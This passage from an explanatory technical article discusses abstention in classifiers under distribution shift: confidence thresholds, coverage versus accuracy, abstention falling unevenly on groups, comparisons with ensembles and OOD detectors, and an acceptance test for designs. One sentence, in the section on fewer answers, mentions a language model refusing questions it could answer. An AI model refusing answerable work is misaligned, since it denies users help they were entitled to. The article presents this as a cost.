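The comparison also changes if abstaining is penalized. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) argues that abstaining under a shift may be worthwhile if its penalty is substantially smaller than the penalty for an error. If $c = 4$ and each abstention loses 0.5 points, B's reward on familiar inputs drops from 0.80 to 0.725, below A's 0.75. B is then better overall only if more than about 2% of inputs are unfamiliar.

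### Fewer answers at the same skill

Model B could be model A with a confidence threshold. The network would be as skilled as before, and the only loss would be the correct answers the threshold blocks. The same kind of loss occurs when a language model refuses questions it could answer or a robot stalls on a task it could complete.

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 experiment, the threshold that gave 79% coverage withheld right answers on about 15% of all pictures and wrong answers on about 6%. Using this threshold is worthwhile if $c$, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is above roughly 2.6.

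Better ranking reduces this loss. In the robot experiments by Singh and colleagues, perfect abstention would have let the robot execute 91% of its decisions with none unsafe. Their system executed 80% and still let some unsafe movements through. Rabanser and Papernot list other reasons why a classifier falls short of the ideal curve, including inputs whose correct label is uncertain and networks too weak for the task. In their tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier's curve was further from the ideal on the pictures that human labellers disagreed about most. Changing the default output cannot recover the answers lost for these reasons, but a stronger network can reduce the part of the shortfall caused by a network too weak for the task.

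### A less accurate network

A new loss or architecture may also make the network's top-scoring label wrong more often. To measure this separately, the designer can temporarily remove the option to abstain. For a reward predictor, this means taking the label with the highest predicted reward, even if that reward is below 0. The network's accuracy on familiar inputs can then be compared directly with an ordinary classifier's.

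If one percent of inputs change from right to wrong, the average score per input falls by $(1+c)/100$ points, or 0.05 when $c = 4$. The 2.6 percentage points of extra error that Meinke and Hein's classifier made on CIFAR-100 would therefore lower the average by 0.13 points if the system answered every input. The drop is smaller if the system abstains on some of the pictures it would newly get wrong.

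Kang and colleagues found similar rewards on familiar inputs, but reward combines accuracy with coverage, so this result doesn't show whether accuracy fell. A reward predictor could be less accurate and make up for it by abstaining on the right inputs. The designer needs to know both accuracy and coverage, because fixing lost accuracy requires better training, while a different threshold may be enough to fix excessive abstention.

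Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar inputs either. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes an earlier study of 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training recipes. Average detection performance rose with accuracy at first, then fell slightly for recipes that raised accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two pictures.

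### Abstention that falls unevenly on groups

An average over familiar inputs can hide a group that gets few answers, or mostly wrong ones. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which some feature usually but not always goes with the correct label. For example, chest X-rays that show fluid around the lungs often also show a tube or other support device, because doctors treat the fluid with tubes. A network may learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones not yet diagnosed.

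On all five datasets, average accuracy on the inputs the system answered rose as it abstained more. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, halving the overall share of inputs answered raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

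Jones and colleagues explain the fall in accuracy by looking at how confidence is distributed. They count confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, so a threshold of 1 removes all answers between −1 and 1. They prove that if a group's distribution is symmetric and meets a condition that normal distributions satisfy, a stricter threshold raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

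For example, suppose the majority group makes up 90% of inputs, and the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Its mean is 1 for the majority and −0.5 for the minority.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always answering | 84% | 31% | 79% |
| Accuracy of answers, threshold of 1 | 96% | 18% | 90% |
| Coverage, threshold of 1 | 52% | 38% | 51% |

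The designer would see average accuracy on answered inputs rise from 79% to 90%, while the minority's accuracy fell from 31% to 18%. However, with $c = 4$, the minority's average reward improves from −2.46 to −1.17, because the system gives far fewer wrong answers. The minority would still be better off if the system never answered for them.

A built-in default would probably have the same weakness, because nothing would trigger it in a network that confidently predicts clear lungs when the tube is missing.

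To separate the effect of abstention from differences in accuracy that already existed, Jones and colleagues compare each real system with a reference that makes the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but chooses them at random, regardless of group. The real systems did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. Training with *group DRO*, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, largely fixed the problem. It made accuracy more equal before any abstention, and the worst group's accuracy then improved as coverage fell. The method needs group labels during training, which a designer may not have.

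Uneven coverage is a drawback even if the answers are accurate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured this in three vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and set one threshold to give about 80% coverage.

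When the confidence score was the top class's lead over the runner-up, the group with the lowest coverage was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. If overall coverage were 80%, a 22-point gap would mean that the network answered on only 58% of that group's pictures. Using the highest logit as the score instead reduced the gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

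The same change worked badly on NICO++, which shows objects in six kinds of surroundings. Using the highest logit raised overall error by about 4 points and error in the worst surroundings by 5 to 7. For one of the three models, it didn't narrow the coverage gap.

A designer can also narrow a coverage gap by adding random noise to the confidence score, since abstaining at random treats all groups alike. But the noise makes the system worse at abstaining when it would be wrong. Sahoo and colleagues therefore check whether a fairer-looking score does better than the original score with noise added. On Waterbirds, the highest logit did better for every model. On NICO++, it did worse for one model and about the same for the other two.

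### Comparisons with thresholds, ensembles and detectors

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that directly compares reward prediction with a calibrated threshold, an ensemble or an OOD detector under distribution shift. Existing benchmarks compare the alternatives with each other, so they show the performance that a built-in default would have to beat.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and reports that more elaborate scores rarely detect a classifier's mistakes better than softmax confidence does. It also cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

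Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, grouping unfamiliar datasets as near, middle or far. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting mistakes on familiar classes for both types of network. For detecting unfamiliar pictures with convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near datasets, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. With fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores for this task mostly measured how poorly a simpler description of the features reproduced them.

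A reward predictor also decides from its output layer, so these results suggest that it would compare worst with feature-based detectors on large shifts. This is an inference, because the benchmark ranks confidence scores and doesn't calculate rewards for fixed payoffs, although it does include networks trained with Deep Gamblers, a loss with its own option to abstain.

Combining the two kinds of evidence may work better than choosing between them. *VOLTA* (2026) describes SIRC, a method that adds further information to softmax confidence, as matching or beating softmax confidence alone across various OOD datasets. *Know When to Abstain* starts from a classical result in statistics, by which the best score for an input is the ratio

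$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c$ is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. Softmax confidence ranks inputs in the same order as this ratio if it equals the true probability of being right, which often fails under shift. The proposed alternative checks whether an input's features lie closer to training examples that the classifier got right or to ones it got wrong, and can add this to a score based on logits. The paper reports consistent improvements over existing scores under covariate shift. A practical difficulty is that a network that has fitted its training data almost perfectly leaves few wrong examples to compare with.

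In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, a five-network ensemble ranked predictions best, but it takes five times as much computation as one network. Rabanser and Papernot also found that the shortfall from the ideal curve grew both on artificially corrupted pictures and on tissue images from a hospital outside the training data.

Singh and colleagues found that an ordinary threshold chosen on held-out data worked almost as well as their calibrated abstention method when both used the same predictor of unsafe movements. With the ordinary threshold, 3.4% of executed movements were unsafe at 79% coverage, compared with 3.1% at 80% coverage for their method. Most of the improvement over never abstaining therefore came from using a threshold with a useful predictor.

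### An acceptance test

A designer can run the missing comparison on their own task:

1. Before training, fix the payoffs, including any cost of abstaining, and a range of error costs around the best estimate. Also fix the largest acceptable loss of reward on familiar inputs and a minimum coverage for each group.
2. Divide the kinds of shift into two sets. Use one set, such as blur and noise, during development, and keep the other, such as a new camera and new classes, for the final test. Choose the strengths of the final shifts without looking at how any system responds to them.
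3. Train the candidate and an ordinary classifier on the same data with the same architecture, at least five times each. If the candidate needs a different architecture, also report the accuracy of both when they have to answer everything.
4. Build the baseline from the ordinary classifier. Apply temperature scaling on held-out familiar data, and answer when the highest probability exceeds $c/(1+c)$. Add an ensemble or a detector if the application could afford to run one.
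5. Record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for familiar inputs, each kind of shift and each group.
6. Calculate the reward at several error costs and several shares of unfamiliar inputs, adjusting every system's decision rule to each error cost.
7. Accept the candidate only if it stays within the limits from step 1 and beats the baseline by more than the variation between training runs.

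The minimum coverage stops a system from passing by abstaining on everything. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), which sets its possible thresholds in advance, prevents this by defining risk as infinite when coverage is zero.

Settling the comparisons first can change the result considerably. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a pilot with one trained policy seemed to show that taking the agent's actions into account raised a detector's AUROC by 0.09. The full test used ten policies per environment and compared each score with one from the same moment of a normal run, and the improvement shrank to 0.010. A simpler version of the detector with the same calibration and smoothing did about as well as the full one, so the idea behind the design contributed little.

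For the invented models, step 6 would give the following differences in average reward, where positive numbers favour B.

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10% | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

With a table like this, someone who expects 1% unfamiliar inputs and someone who expects 30% can use the same test. But this comparison would fail step 4, because A has no threshold, and step 6, because neither model adjusted its decisions to the error cost.

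The test set also has to be large enough, because rare mistakes have a large effect on the reward. Suppose B is A with a threshold and $c = 4$. On familiar inputs, B earns 0.05 more on average, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.027 with 1,000 inputs and 0.009 with 10,000. A test on 1,000 inputs could easily miss the difference, even though both models are tested on the same inputs. Each group also needs a large enough sample. For a group that makes up 5% of inputs, a designer who wants the precision of the 10,000-input test would need to choose 200,000 inputs at random or deliberately collect 10,000 from that group.
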